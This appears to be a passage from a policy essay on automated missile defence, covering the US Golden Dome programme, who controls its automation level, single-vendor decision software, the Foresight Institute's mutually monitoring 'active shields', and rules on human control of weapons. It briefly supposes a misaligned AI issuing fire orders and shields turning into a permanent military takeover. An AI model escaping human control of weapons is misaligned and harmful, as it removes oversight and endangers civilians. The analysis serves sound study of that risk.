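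Hard physical limits are probably the most underrated safeguard in the table. An interceptor that carries fuel for only 50 kilometres cannot hit a distant country, whether the order comes from a faulty classifier, a misaligned AI, a plotter or a foreign hacker. A software limit is much weaker, since an intruder could change it as easily as the Juniper intruder changed one constant in a firewall. The drawback of a physical limit is also easier to estimate in advance. Ignoring overlap, covering the contiguous United States would take about 260 sites if each battery had a range of 100 kilometres, and more than 1,000 if the range were 50 kilometres.

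### Golden Dome's sliding scale

The United States now faces these choices with Golden Dome. The Pentagon wants a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the whole shield by 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon has not made the design public. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, including one in June at White Sands in New Mexico, concentrated on the command software and the links between sensors and weapons. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but officials have released too few details for outsiders to judge what the tests required.

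Golden Dome's cost and funding are uncertain. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress has already provided nearly $25 billion. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. DefenseScoop reports that senators drafting the ordinary budget objected to this and offered to add $9.4 billion to that budget instead. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was at risk without an agreement. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the White House asked Congress in November to allow $5 billion more in spending under the stopgap budget.

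Guetlein said at a conference on 14 September that control of the shield could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military could move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerated.

A rough calculation supports this plan. If the imagined national shield made mistakes at Patriot's rate and ran automatically all the time, it would fire on almost 1,500 harmless aircraft a year. If it ran automatically for only half an hour a year, it would fire on one roughly every twelve years. But if false warnings come once a year and real attacks once a century, about 99 percent of the times the shield becomes automatic would be false alarms. It would then have the most freedom to fire when its sensors were giving false information, so its error rate could easily be higher than usual.

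In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome and agree that people could not approve every shot in a large attack. But they object that Guetlein described a slider without settling who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens when an adversary has learned what moves the slider.

Any choice of who or what can change the shield's level of automation carries a risk. If only the president can change it, an enemy gains by striking quickly or cutting the president's communications. If a duty commander can, one officer's mistake could free thousands of interceptors to fire. If software can, an enemy might use decoys to trigger automatic fire while many airliners are flying. The military could reduce the danger by requiring two officials out of three to raise the level, letting any one of them lower it, and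 making the higher level expire after half an hour unless they renew it. These rules would make the shield easier to restrain, but they would also let a single disloyal official weaken it during an attack.

Too little authority to act can also be dangerous. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe drones flying over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later, a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and no one fired an interceptor. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had a similar problem telling returning aircraft from incoming attackers, but they fired on a friendly jet. A rule strict enough to have saved the jet could make an attack like the one on Tower 22 more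 likely to succeed.

Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. They point to Israel, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without anyone's approval. This works well for sirens because a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Israel has also tested its rules against thousands of real launches, and Golden Dome will have no comparable record. Rules written in advance are still better than rules improvised during an attack, but the Israeli example gives little reason to trust them with weapons.

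Interceptors in orbit also rule out the most useful hard limit, a ban on firing at targets above enemy territory. They have to hit a long-range missile while its engines are burning, usually in the first three to five minutes of flight, when it is often still above that territory. A rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much the same at that stage, and well over 200 rockets fly to orbit each year. Most governments announce such launches, which helps a great deal, but a shield would have to hold fire on an unannounced launch unless other evidence showed that it was an attack.

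### A decision layer with one owner

Gopalaswamy and Dant say the government has been buying sensors and weapons without buying the "decision layer", which connects them and assigns interceptors to incoming missiles. They warn that if one company provided this layer, it would become a single point of failure and give that company leverage over the government.

Building two decision layers does not easily avoid the problem. Imagine 100 incoming missiles and 100 interceptors. A single system can assign one interceptor to each missile. If two systems control 50 interceptors each, and neither knows the other's choices, each might pick 50 missiles at random. On average, 25 missiles would be assigned two interceptors and 25 would be assigned none. Dividing the sky in advance would help with ground-based interceptors, but interceptors in orbit keep moving, so the two systems would have to keep agreeing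 on new divisions.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend open interfaces, which let the government replace one company's software with another's, and a neutral integrator to make everyone's equipment work together. These measures give a supplier less power over the government. They help much less with a technical failure during an attack, when nobody has time to replace anything, and the integrator would know how all the equipment connects, which is information an attacker would want. A simpler backup system, with fixed assignments and no code in common with the main system, might miss a quarter of the missiles and still be far better than no defense.

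The Golden Dome office has set up a consortium of nine vendors to guide the network's development, and its vice director says the design relies on "disaggregation", or spreading functions over many separate parts. But nine companies can still produce a single program whose flaws affect all the parts that use it. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the same command system could be extended to American forces overseas. That would save money and help units share what they see, which the Patriot crews of 2003 badly needed. But a single fault or intrusion could then disable the defences of the homeland and of the forces abroad at once.

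### Many shields or one

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* argues against putting any single power in charge of defence. It warns that as dangerous technology becomes cheaper, a few people may eventually be able to kill everyone. A world government with total surveillance might stop them, but the institute thinks it would be a terrible remedy. Such power would attract the people most eager to abuse it, and even honest leaders could face extortion. If the government destroyed itself, it might destroy civilisation too. Other states might also attack to prevent its creation.

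The institute proposes multipolar active shields, a "mutually suspicious" system in which many separate defences monitor each other as well as watching for attacks. If one used force illegitimately, the others would jointly shut it down. Encryption would hide sensor data unless the sensors detected something on an agreed list, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether a bag contains explosives. Every machine able to kill would carry a recorder, and the public would eventually see the footage.

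All the failures described so far are worse with a single shield, because there is nothing to fall back on. But adding shields creates more places to break in and more pairs that might fight. With *n* shields there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three shields make three pairs and ten make 45. The table uses invented figures. Each shield has a 1 percent chance of capture each year, a tenth of that chance comes from a flaw all the shields share, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to fight.

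| Number of shields | At least one captured | Most of them captured | A fight between shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 0.10% | 4.4% |

On these figures, three shields give nearly all the available protection against a takeover. Increasing the number to ten adds almost no protection, because the shared flaw remains, and makes fighting about fifteen times as likely. The flaw matters more if it is common. If all the shields ran the same company's AI model, adding more would create more entry points and more chances of conflict while providing little of the promised independence.

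The institute's scheme also needs at least three shields of similar strength. If only the United States and China have one, neither can call on a majority to restrain the other, and they again face Jervis's security dilemma. Drexler's proposal for two cooperating great powers relies instead on inspection and agreement, and seems more realistic for the next decade or two.

The most dangerous part of the scheme is the rule that the other shields should shut down a rogue one. A false engagement looks like an illegitimate use of force, so if one shield shot down a neighbour's airliner by accident, the others might attack it together, and it would defend itself. That would be a flash war with more participants, caused by a rule the scheme had deliberately included. Requiring a pause and access to the recorder's data before anyone used force would reduce the danger, but it would also give a shield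 that really had gone rogue more time to act. The institute's footage would come too late to help, because the delay before its release might start at twenty years.

The Foresight Institute admits much of this. It says it has "no simple answer" to the danger that one side will deploy first and frighten another into attacking. It also fears that an active shield might itself be a permanent military takeover. And it expects governments to take the easier course of deploying automated enforcement before anyone knows how to make machines resist corrupt orders as soldiers sometimes do.

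### Rules on human control

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds only the US military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop. The first version, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised in 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Michael Horowitz, whose survey of automation bias covered nine countries, presented the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

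The directive sends most new autonomous weapons to senior officials for review, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or very large attacks. Patriot and Aegis, the systems behind the best-documented mistakes, fit that description. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so a cyber-defence agent with control of every military computer would fall outside it. Golden Dome probably does not fit the exemption because it would defend a whole country, though officials can waive the review for urgent military needs. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a provision that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

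The rule's scope is also unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. With a slider like Guetlein's, the same shield could count as semi-autonomous one day and autonomous the next. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring Golden Dome's decision layer clearly under review, which seems right because that software would choose the targets.

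Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Yearly reviews could keep the rules in line with the technology, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks, including friendly fire. He added that American forces could lose access to bases after an accident abroad, which gives an adversary a reason to trick a hastily built system into causing one.

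Congress may turn part of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and keep records of how they chose their targets. It would also collect reports on failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence on how often automated defences go wrong. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds. Congress had not finished the annual defence bill by early December.

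Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain's rule is "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies how much time or information a person needs before their approval counts, so a crew member who presses a button on the computer's advice could satisfy the wording of all of them.

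The clearest rule covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. It was the first time US and Chinese leaders had made that commitment together, but it was a political statement without a treaty or inspections to enforce it. The Senate committee's draft would go further for the United States by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

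Both the Lima statement and the Senate draft concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither stops AI from producing the warning a leader acts on. They also don't specify which humans must decide. Perimeter, if it works as Yarynich described, would comply with the Lima statement because the officers in the bunker are human.
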